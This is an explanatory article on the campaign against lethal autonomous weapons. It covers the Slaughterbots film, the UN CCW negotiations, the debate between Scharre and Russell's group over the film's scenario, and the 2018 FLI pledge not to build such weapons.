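# The Slaughterbots film and the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons: how the campaign worked and what later AI risk campaigns took from it

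## Autonomous weapons, the UN talks and the campaigners before the film

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Non-governmental organisations have campaigned for an international ban since 2013. Diplomats in Geneva began debating the issue in 2014, and AI researchers joined the campaign in large numbers from 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, contributed two well-known pieces to the campaign. In November 2017, FLI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about cheap drones that choose and kill people. In July 2018, FLI published a pledge whose signers promised to take no part in making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

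### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own targets, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell compares such a weapon to a chess program. A programmer writes the program and someone presses start, but neither of them chooses the moves, and the game soon reaches positions that no one has seen before. Similarly, the operator of an autonomous weapon decides to launch it and may describe what it should look for. But which person or vehicle it attacks depends on what its camera picks up after launch, and the operator cannot know that in advance.

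The usual example of a weapon that fits the definition is a small armed quadcopter that searches an area for people who match a stored description and kills those it finds. A remotely piloted drone doesn't fit, because a human chooses its targets. Anti-missile systems are harder to classify. They meet part of the definition, because once switched on they can select and shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. Russell excludes them as "autonomous but not lethal", since their targets are missiles and not people. An organiser of a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, writing in The Conversation, excluded the Phalanx, a gun system that protects ships, because it is defensive and the letter sought a ban only on offensive weapons.

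The two grounds can lead to different conclusions. The same article describes a Samsung sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas, which has an automatic mode that can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. A government could call that robot defensive even though it targets people. State delegations at the UN have moved away from any test of purpose. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human has set the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told delegates in September 2026 that the description rests on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for; on that reading,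 calling a weapon defensive does not exempt it.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under one treaty, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States concluded it in Geneva in 1980 to restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike soldiers and civilians alike, and by March 2025 it had 128 members. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the treaty as a framework. The main treaty contains general provisions, and five attached protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Members can negotiate further protocols. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that, unlike a declaration or code of conduct, creates legal duties for the states that join it.

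CCW members agreed in 2013 to take up the subject and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations. It is open to all members and prepares proposals that the full membership can adopt or reject.

Under the consensus rule, a decision in the CCW passes only if no member state objects. A protocol needs consensus three times, first for the expert group's report, then for the conference of members to open negotiations, and finally for the negotiated text. A single objection at any stage is enough to block it. Delegations often soften a sentence before anyone objects, in the hope of keeping a likely objector on board. In November 2026, by the campaigners' own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding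 instrument on autonomous weapons*, a large majority of members supported new law, but Russia still kept the word "negotiate" out of the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

Disarmament groups have long complained about the consensus rule. An edition of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* accuses states of systematically using it as a veto. Some delegations want to keep the rule. Turkey's delegation told the expert group in September 2026 that the talks are most productive inside the CCW and by consensus. There is a serious case for that view, because a text that the United States and Russia have accepted has some chance of restraining the armies most able to build these weapons, whereas a text adopted without their agreement would bind only the states that chose to join.

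The veto also applies only within the CCW. States can take a treaty to the UN General Assembly, which does not require unanimity. They did so in 1996 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after it had stalled in another body that worked by consensus, and Russell expected the same to happen with autonomous weapons.

### Stop Killer Robots and FLI

Non-governmental organisations launched the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 to win a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its member organisations include human rights and peace groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Dutch group PAX. In *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), the roboticist Noel Sharkey said the coalition wanted to "ensure meaningful human control for every attack", not to ban civilian or military autonomous systems in general.

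The coalition's first argument is that civilians need protection. When Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell in February 2013 to ask for his support, it said that a robot might mistake children with toy guns for fighters and would have no compassion to hold it back. This argument rests on the principle of distinction in the laws of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and, by extension, weapons that cannot tell them from soldiers. Human Rights Watch was still making the same case in 2026, when its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The coalition's second argument is that a machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets violates their dignity by reducing them to data, even when it makes no mistake.

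The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded FLI a year later, in March 2014. Autonomous weapons were one of its concerns, along with advanced AI, nuclear war and biotechnology. It is a single organisation with staff and donors, rather than a coalition. It brought the campaign contacts among AI researchers and technology founders, whom the coalition had more trouble reaching.

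FLI and Russell based their case on arms races and scale. Russell argues that a weapon with no human operator can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range. Because each weapon doesn't need its own supervisor, the number that can attack at once depends on how many the attacker owns, not on how many trained people are available. Russell imagines a million of them in one shipping container, a scenario he calls speculative. If it proved possible, a handful of people could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and a conflict could escalate from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any line at which outsiders would know to intervene.

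The two sets of arguments differ in whether they depend on the weapons making mistakes. American and British delegations have told the CCW that automated targeting can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. If machines do become better than soldiers at recognising a legitimate target, the worry about toy guns becomes much weaker. The worry about scale remains, because a weapon that reliably finds its targets is also better at killing every man of fighting age in a city. This is why Russell came to regard the focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". The dignity argument does not depend on error either, but Russell doubted that moral appeals would move governments that distrust one another's morals, so he tried to appeal to their self-interest.

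That appeal has its own weakness, because a government that believes swarms are cheap and decisive may conclude that it should get them first. When Russell put the case to the CCW in April 2015, he found the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela delighted and the Americans and British displeased. He suspected that the Americans and British were thinking of military superiority over future rivals.

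The two organisations still worked together. The coalition welcomed FLI's 2015 letter and hosted the event in Geneva where Russell first showed the film.

### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

An open letter is a public, signed text that asks others, usually governments or companies, to act. The first of the two open letters on autonomous weapons was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and FLI organised it. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, announced it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires.

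The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is short and almost entirely about the arms race. The signers held that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", while Human Rights Watch was speaking of 20 to 30 years. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead, a race would be "virtually inevitable". Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, the signers expected them to be mass-produced, become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and be sold to terrorists and warlords. They also wrote that chemists and biologists had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that AI researchers likewise did not want others to tarnish their field and cause a public backlash. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". "Meaningful human control" was the coalition's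 phrase, but the letter uses the word "civilians" only once, in a sentence about how AI could make battlefields safer.

The philosopher Jai Galliott answered within days that weapons of this kind already existed and that UN bans were virtually useless. The organiser replied in The Conversation that anti-personnel mines had also existed before they were banned, and argued that stigma had limited the use of some weapons even where states broke the relevant treaty or never joined it. Stigma here means shared moral disapproval that discourages building or using a weapon, whether or not it is legal.

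The number of signatories depends on when they were counted and who was included. The earliest figures are in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, and in Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The Stop Killer Robots coalition gave its own count in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) and later updated it.

| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Other signers | Source |
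|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2015 | over 1,000 | not given | CSER |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Spring 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Russell |
| Undated (counter on the letter's web page) | 34,378 signatures in all | not separated | Future of Life Institute |

About one in seven signers was a researcher, which isn't clear when someone quotes only the total. These researchers included much of the field's leadership, among them 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Twenty-one of the lab's staff signed too. The list is good evidence that many prominent experts agreed, but not of what share of the field did, since nobody recorded who read the letter and declined.

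Company founders sent the second letter, dated 20 August 2017, to the CCW itself. The organisers had timed it for the expert group's first meeting, due to open the next day, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 founders from 26 countries, while Conn (2017), in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, counted nearly 100 companies. The signatories included Elon Musk and two DeepMind founders, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

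These signers wrote that their companies were building technology that others might turn into weapons, and that they therefore felt "especially responsible". Their request was vaguer than the headlines suggested. Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) never uses the word "ban". In it, the founders urged states to find means of preventing an arms race and protecting civilians, and "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The demand for a ban was in the accompanying press release, as Fortune (2017) noted at the time, so a founder could sign the letter without endorsing the ban that the press reported. The 2018 pledge was meant to commit its signers to something in their own work, which neither letter had done.

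### Four levels of success

Whether the film and the pledge worked depends on which of four effects one considers. The first is attention, or how many people watched, signed or read about them. The second is whether the campaign changed what people think of autonomous weapons. The third is whether it changed how signers and companies act, such as which contracts they accept or turn down. The fourth is whether it changed what states decide in UN negotiations and what they buy for their armies.

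Evidence that the campaign reached people does not prove that it changed their opinions, and evidence of changed opinions does not prove a change in conduct or policy. Someone who watches a film about killer drones may have opposed them already, and someone who opposes them may still work for a company that sells to the military. The signers of 2015 wrote that most AI researchers had no interest in building AI weapons, so a signer who never builds one may be carrying on as before. In a 2022 essay, Russell reported that the film had millions of views and that the talks were "at a standstill". But if one objection can stop a treaty, the lack of a treaty is poor evidence of how many other governments the campaign persuaded.

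## The film Slaughterbots and the dispute over its scenario

### How the film was made

Russell had warned in talks at the United Nations and elsewhere that a few people could launch as many autonomous weapons as they could buy. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior US Defense Department official who had consulted experts and assured him "with a straight face" that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the software that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell reasoned that if an official at that level had missed the point, probably everyone else had too, and that a video would make it clear.

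He wrote a one-page treatment and then happened to meet the writers and film-makers of Space Digital, a British effects company. They worked through drafts of a script until little of the treatment remained. The best-known scene, in which a chief executive demonstrates the weapon on a stage, came entirely from the company. FLI agreed to fund the production once the outline was roughly settled.

The team had been calling the weapons "drones", but Russell knew the word upset American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into talks about autonomous ones. He thought the production team had come up with "slaughterbots" as one of 10 or 15 candidate names. All the drones in the film were computer-generated, including the one that sits in the executive's palm.

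### The plot and what each part is for

The film lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and has two storylines, followed by a short address from Russell. In the first storyline, the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, presents a palm-sized drone to a live audience in the style of a phone launch. The drone can dodge, recognise faces and kill, and he demonstrates it on a mannequin. He tells the audience that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that nothing can stop the swarm.

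The pitch explains the technology quickly. It also gives the most frightening claims to an executive who is proud of them and presents mass killing as a selling point. The engineer Robert Marks, in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), complained that the film reduced drone developers to "mere stereotypical warmongers". When Crowder asked whether the executive was right that no countermeasure works, Russell answered, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?", but added that he knew of no effective countermeasure himself.

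The second storyline consists largely of invented news reports. Swarms kill members of the US Congress, then student activists in several countries whom the attackers have identified through social media. Police patrol empty streets, and nobody finds out who sent the drones. These scenes are meant to convince the viewer that the weapon will spread beyond the armies that ordered it, that it can select victims by their opinions, and that whoever uses it may escape blame. Seeing legislators and students killed may also unsettle viewers in rich democracies who feel safe from distant wars.

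Russell then appears as himself for about forty seconds. He tells viewers that the film shows the result of miniaturising and combining existing technologies, that AI could do great good, "even in defense", and that there is still time to prevent what they have just watched. This ending turns what would otherwise be a horror story into a forecast, with a ban as the remedy.

The executive is selling the weapon to governments, and a few minutes later unknown killers have it in large numbers. The film doesn't explain how they obtained it or why no defence worked. Most of the later criticism concerned these omissions.

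### Screening, audience and the Terminator pictures

Russell presented the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the first day of the expert group's first meeting. More than 70 countries took part, according to Cussins. Coverage of the film was mostly favourable, and Russell later quoted CNN's description of it as the "most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". Many of his colleagues in AI mistook the executive's presentation for a real one. He saw their mistake as a sign of how close the technology was, though it also reflects the skill of the effects artists.

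On 5 December 2017 Crowder wrote that the film had hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube. By 22 December the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a critic of the film, had reported over 2 million views and dozens of news stories. FLI claimed over 70 million views, and awards at Cannes, in its press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (30 November 2021), but did not break the figure down by platform or explain what it counted as a view. Scharre's figure is safer for the first six weeks because he had no reason to exaggerate the film's reach. FLI's later figure may well be right, but FLI had paid for the film and was promoting its sequel.

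Russell also claimed in 2022 that stills from *Slaughterbots* "gradually began to replace Terminators" in press illustrations of autonomous weapons. If true, this would matter more than the view count, because the film would have corrected the confusion that led him to make it. He gave no count of pictures, and a fair test would need one from a sample of articles published before and after November 2017, leaving out those about the film itself. Examples are easy to find. In 2018 Mind Matters used a still of the executive holding the drone, and so did *Drones* (2024), on DSHR's Blog, but both pieces discuss the film and would have used its pictures anyway.

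Some evidence also counts against Russell's claim, including a passage in his own essay. A few lines before the claim about stills, he complained that the media "persist in associating autonomous weapons with rampaging Terminator-style robots". The word is certainly still in use. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre spoke of competitors who "go to Terminators". The film gave picture editors a second image to choose from, but the claim that it replaced the Terminator rests on Russell's impression.

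### The 2021 sequel

FLI released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before a major CCW conference in Geneva. It shows the weapons being used by any group that wants to kill large numbers of particular people, and it passed two million views on YouTube in just over a week. It made a more specific demand than the first film and followed the International Committee of the Red Cross in calling for a binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. FLI's mailing to its supporters, *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2021), directed readers to an Amnesty International petition.

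FLI also used the release to answer its critics, writing that some had called the first film unrealistic but that since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". This claim depends on a change in the word's meaning. In 2017, slaughterbots were palm-sized drones that flew in swarms and hunted individuals. In 2021, FLI defined a slaughterbot as any weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. The new definition includes much larger machines used singly, which the 2017 meaning did not cover.

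### Why killing would scale with money

Both films are based on Russell's argument about scale, which he explained to Crowder by comparing autonomous weapons to Google. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as needed, and the company buys more hardware when demand grows. Russell argued that "you can have as much death as you want" if a machine makes the decision to kill.

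Russell acknowledged that the argument applies only to large numbers of drones. An attacker with a few dozen, he told Crowder, may as well use human pilots, who were still more effective. Autonomy becomes necessary at tens of thousands, because nobody could find enough pilots. So a small group with a small arsenal gains little from autonomy, and a treaty could achieve most of its purpose by preventing mass production. Russell compared this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has kept large quantities of chemical weapons off the market without making them hard to produce.

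Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, attached prices to the argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He posted it on a forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members rank causes by how much harm they could prevent, and he argued among other things that governing these weapons would be practice for governing advanced AI. He assumed that mass production could bring the price of one weapon down to $100. If half of them succeed, each death takes two weapons, or $200. He doubled that to cover delivery and arrived at $400 a death. In general,

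cost per death = unit price × delivery factor ÷ share that succeed.

At $400 each, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Aguirre compared this with a nuclear strike. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and he cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton explosion over downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. An $80 million warhead would therefore also cost $400 per death, not counting the billions a state must first spend on development. The executive in the film was selling at about the same rate. At Aguirre's price, $25 million would buy 62,500 deaths, or half the population of a city of 125,000.

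Every input to Aguirre's formula is open to dispute. A commenter on his post objected to the unit price, saying that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres and that consumer models with a range of kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. As a partial check, Schneier on Security's *The Future of Drone Warfare* quotes a Ukrainian instructor who put the cost of a front-line attack drone at up to $400, though that drone has a human pilot. The success rate is even less certain. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets. The table puts those two figures into the formula.

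| Assumptions | Unit price | Share that succeed | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's own | $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| Ukrainian unit price | $400 | 50% | $1,600 | $160 million |
| Ukrainian price and losses | $400 | 25% | $3,200 | $320 million |

The comparison is rough, since Ukrainian drones are bigger than the film's and target soldiers and vehicle crews who expect them. Even so, an eightfold increase leaves the total within the budget of most governments, so the unit price probably doesn't determine whether such an attack is feasible. The fixed success rate is the weaker part of the estimate. It treats the hundred-thousandth victim as no harder to reach than the first, although by then everyone would know about the attack and many would have taken cover. The formula also leaves out the cost of developing the weapon and building a factory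 to make 200,000 of them.

### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

The most detailed public argument about the film ran for six weeks in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Scharre opened it on 22 December 2017 with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. He works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and from 2009 to 2012 he led the Defense Department group behind the American policy directive on autonomy in weapons. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote of the film, but he thought it failed miserably as an argument for a ban.

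Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He objected to four things that a viewer has to assume before the plot can work, which Mind Matters quotes in full:

- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

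He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn of FLI replied on 23 January 2018 in "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'", which bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. Scharre published the final reply on 1 February, and CNAS (2018) also published it. He opened by observing that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible. He thought their disagreement had as much to do with sociology, politics and the way institutions react to technology.

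### Whether the weapon was feasible

After Russell's presentation to the November 2017 meeting, the Russian ambassador in Geneva asked angrily, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and declared that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Scharre used the same phrase about the film, but he meant its politics, while the ambassador was making a checkable prediction about engineering.

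Russell gave a much shorter estimate. He told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years without any research breakthrough. One reason he gave was that a weapon that works half the time is good enough, whereas a self-driving car must hardly ever fail. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a charge as small as the film's on a model head and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive. The ambassador's reply treated autonomous weapons as a problem for the far future. The media scholar Jutta Weber has argued that for years people presented them either that way or as a problem that human oversight would always contain.

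The first reported use in combat came within three years, if the report is right. Russell cites a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya, according to which Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones took part in attacks on retreating fighters in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a multicopter the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. Russell writes that the drones "autonomously" pursued the fighters, but that word is his own. The phrase he quotes from the UN report, "hunted down and remotely engaged", would describe a piloted drone equally well. The UN investigators also named ordinary combat drones as possible attackers, and they did not establish which mode the Kargu-2 was in or whether it killed anyone. The report is good evidence that a drone advertised as autonomous reached a battlefield by 2020, but weak evidence that one chose its own victims there. FLI's 2021 statement that slaughterbots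 "have been used" was more confident than this source justifies.

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, mostly about weapons that are only partly autonomous. DSHR's Blog said in December 2024 that the war had "not yet produced" slaughterbots but had come much closer to doing so. According to Choussat, human pilots still flew most small attack drones in July 2026, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and left only the last stretch of the attack to software. Pilots are still needed mainly because software cannot reliably tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy or recognise a decoy.

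Some units have gone further. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes small Ukrainian swarms whose drones coordinate among themselves under a single pilot and can attack autonomously once a human has decided to use force. "You set the target and they do the rest," an officer explained. Whether these count as autonomous weapons depends on what "the target" means. They fit the definition if the human picks a stretch of trench and the drones choose whom to hit there, but not if the human picks a specific vehicle. Either way, one person now directs several weapons at once, a modest version of the change Russell predicted.

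Militaries also use AI in much more than small drones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines already in service, along with software that supports targeting decisions in real time. The ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years therefore now looks far too long for autonomous attack in general. The weapon in the film, thousands of palm-sized drones that each find a named person, has not appeared in any war, although Choussat thinks most of the necessary technology is available.

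### Mass production

Russell and his co-writers argued that governments would build such weapons in quantity, citing what the United States was already buying. The Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, was in mass production, and its maker had begun to sell a launcher for several at a time. It needed a radio link and a human operator, but a Defense Department programme aimed to let drones work with only intermittent contact. In 2016 the US Air Force had released 103 unarmed Perdix micro-drones from three fighter jets, which flew as a group. The four writers doubted that reconnaissance alone required so many drones in close formation, and they expected an arms race to make such drones smaller, cheaper and more numerous.

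They were right that drones would be used in large numbers. According to Choussat, small drones now cause 80 per cent of the casualties in Ukraine. DSHR's Blog estimates that the war has cut the cost of a precision strike by a factor of 10 to 100. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, on Schneier on Security, cites a Ukrainian raid in which 117 drones, estimated to cost $300 each, struck Russian bombers and other aircraft. Ukraine valued the aircraft it destroyed at $7 billion.

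But Scharre objected to a narrower claim, that governments would produce micro-drones *as weapons of mass destruction*. The Switchblade and Perdix examples show an interest in small drones and in groups of drones, not in killing civilians by the thousand. The war has not provided evidence of that interest either. Armies have bought drones to hit soldiers, vehicles, ships and aircraft, and for that they want weapons that discriminate between targets. Choussat, who takes the danger of mass-casualty swarms very seriously, concedes that most countries have no motive to build weapons for indiscriminate use. He expects the interest to come from weaker states that want a deterrent or want to arm others cheaply.

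The commenter under Aguirre's post went further, saying that nobody seemed to be developing slaughterbots in public three years after the film, which suggested that they were neither easy to make nor very useful. Aguirre replied that the film was always meant as speculation, and that nobody held the absence of a full-scale nuclear war against *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about one. He also cited the Kargu. His first reply is sound, since a warning can be valid even if the event has not yet occurred. But each year without such a weapon slightly weakens the film's claim to be a near-term forecast.

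### Defences

Scharre thought it absurd that the film showed people as helpless against the drones. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones. He added that "something as simple as chicken wire" could stop the ones in the film. He also expected defences to grow with the danger, and told Breaking Defense that a larger threat gives more people a reason to pay for them.

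In their reply, the four doubted that defences would come in time, citing the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few governments have had a stronger motive to find a countermeasure. Yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, they wrote, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5 per cent effective, lower than at the start. The case shows that a strong incentive does not guarantee a quick solution, though it cannot settle what will happen with drones. Russell gave Crowder a further reason for doubt. He agreed that defenders could meet a swarm with a swarm of their own, but said they would need one waiting nearly everywhere that someone might attack.

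The forum commenter argued that cheap drones have little range, so an attack from one place would cover a limited area. It would also be noisy, and people would warn each other by phone within minutes. Most people in a city are already indoors or in vehicles, and the rest would soon join them until the drones' batteries ran out. Aguirre called this speculative. He said it assumed that attackers would not improve their weapons while defenders installed protection at every exposed place, and that even then societies would face great expense and fear. The commenter replied that anyone who expects attackers to improve should expect defenders to improve too.

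Since 2022 both sides in Ukraine have tested this daily. Chicken wire was a fair guess, as nets now hang over miles of Ukrainian roads. Nets, jamming, guns and interceptor drones help to explain why so many attack drones never reach their targets. The executive's "unstoppable" is therefore wrong for the drones that exist. Scharre was also somewhat too confident, because the quarter that get through have been enough to shape the war. When jamming became effective, drone makers turned to fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, and inventors then began to work on devices that cut the cables. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, writes that "every measure has countermeasures". The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* compares the pattern with the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

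These results are hard to apply to the film for two reasons. Jamming works by breaking the link between pilot and drone or by confusing satellite navigation, and a fully autonomous drone may depend on neither. Soldiers at the front also expect drones at any hour, unlike the film's victims, who are sitting in a lecture hall. Choussat doubts that any city could be covered the way a military road can. The war has disproved the claim that no defence exists, but it has not tested a defence of civilians in peacetime.

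### Terrorists and the black market

Scharre argued that governments are quite capable of keeping military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands but can do nothing about crude ones, because the technology that turns a hobby drone into a simple autonomous weapon is "already too ubiquitous to stop". A ban would therefore not help against the weapons terrorists could actually get. He also doubted that a ban would cover the film's drones, since they distinguish between people rather well.

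Russell and his co-writers argued that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47s and be far cheaper to use, because nobody has to train, feed or transport a person to go with each one. They cited an estimate of $2 billion for the 2015 budget of the Islamic State group, probably enough for millions of such weapons "if they were available on the black market". Autonomy would shift power towards non-state groups, which treaties and trade restrain least, because they cannot yet attack on a large scale as states can with tanks, aircraft and soldiers. The whole argument depends on a black-market supply, which would require some government to order the weapons in bulk and then lose or sell a great many of them.

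Russell conceded Scharre's point about crude weapons and narrowed the treaty's purpose to preventing mass production. He told Breaking Defense that no spy agency could find everyone who built a few drones, but a treaty could stop factories from making them in bulk. In December 2017 he told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even. He saw a partial ban on anti-personnel weapons as a possible compromise.

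Small weapons do get past controls. Russell notes that Kargu drones reached Libya during a complete UN arms embargo. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre, a critic of the film's scenario, listed two attacks from the preceding weeks, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually true swarms. But he did not think non-state groups would reach a scale that could reasonably be described as weapons of mass destruction.

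That forecast has held up better than the film's. DSHR's Blog says that non-state groups and even individuals can carry out precision strikes, as Scharre expected. But a state at war launched the raid with 117 drones, and Choussat, writing in 2026, still described a swarm attack on a city as a future danger. The forum commenter had pointed out that an order for hundreds of thousands of killing machines is an industrial undertaking that a hidden group could not manage. Aguirre largely agreed, writing that for attacks with more than a thousand casualties, "the far greater risk is smaller state actors producing or buying them". This worry is more defensible than the film's, in which the killers have no name or country, though Aguirre added that weapons sold to small states can later pass to others.

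### The danger the film left out

By 2020 Aguirre considered another risk "probably most worrisome": autonomous weapons might start or widen a war by accident. An army wants its own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so each side has reason to make its machines less predictable and faster. Two such forces might then react to each other before any human could intervene. Aguirre cited Scharre's doctoral dissertation, in which Scharre concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability. Scharre was still worried when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He compared the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs drive down a stock market within moments, and asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed. The film's best-known critic and its defenders agree about this risk, but *Slaughterbots* doesn't depict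 it.

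## The 2018 pledge and its list of signers

On 18 July 2018, eight months after Russell showed *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a pledge aimed at the people who might one day build such weapons. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is under 300 words long and contains a moral claim, a practical claim, a call on governments and a promise by the signers about their own conduct.

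### The four clauses

The signers first agree that nobody should ever hand "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. They argue that if a machine decides, someone else, or nobody, will be culpable for the death. Like the coalition's dignity argument, this objection would stand even if the machine never made a mistake. A defender of the weapons could reply that the commander who launches one is responsible, just as with a missile. That reply is convincing when the commander knows roughly whom the weapon will hit, but much less so when the commander cannot know.

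The signers' practical claim is that lethal autonomous weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". Killing people is usually risky, difficult and possible to trace. The signers argue that these weapons would remove all three obstacles, and that surveillance data would make them more useful for oppression. The film's second storyline illustrates this argument. The signers add that a single group could set off an arms race that the world has no means of managing.

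These are forecasts about international politics, and the only support for them in the text is that "thousands of AI researchers agree". That claim had some basis, since thousands had already signed the 2015 letter, but it makes the list of names part of the argument, because researchers who signed the pledge were helping to make the claim true.

Next, the signers call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. This is weaker than demanding a ban, because a norm can be voluntary. Some readers still took it for a ban. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, signed as an organisation and announced that it had "pledged to seek a ban". Futurism's *Leaders Who Pledged Not To Build Autonomous Killing Machines* stated that 26 governments had already banned the weapons and that anyone who wanted to build one would have to go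 elsewhere. Those governments had only endorsed the call for an international ban, and FLI listed them below the pledge as "independent" of it.

The signers pledge to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. "Support" is the broadest word, and what it rules out depends on the signer. For the investment firm Vy Capital it presumably means funding, and for University College London a research partnership. For the British MP Alex Sobel it might mean a vote on defence spending.

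After calling for laws against autonomous weapons, the signers introduce their own promise with the words "These currently being absent", which makes the promise a stopgap. They do not say whether it would lapse if states agreed on a weak law that allowed some of the weapons they had renounced.

### From asking to promising

An open letter works only if the people it addresses act, but signers can keep a pledge whatever Russia or the United States decides. Someone who signed the 2015 letter could later work on an autonomous weapon and consistently say that they still wanted a treaty and would stop once there was one. Doing the same work after signing the 2018 pledge would break it.

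Any respected name strengthens a letter, but a pledge restrains only signers who might otherwise have done what they renounce. A philosopher loses nothing by promising not to manufacture drones, but an engineer at a company with defence contracts may lose a job. A pledge also tends to deter the people it would restrain most, because they have the most to lose by signing. A long list may therefore consist largely of people who would have refused the work anyway.

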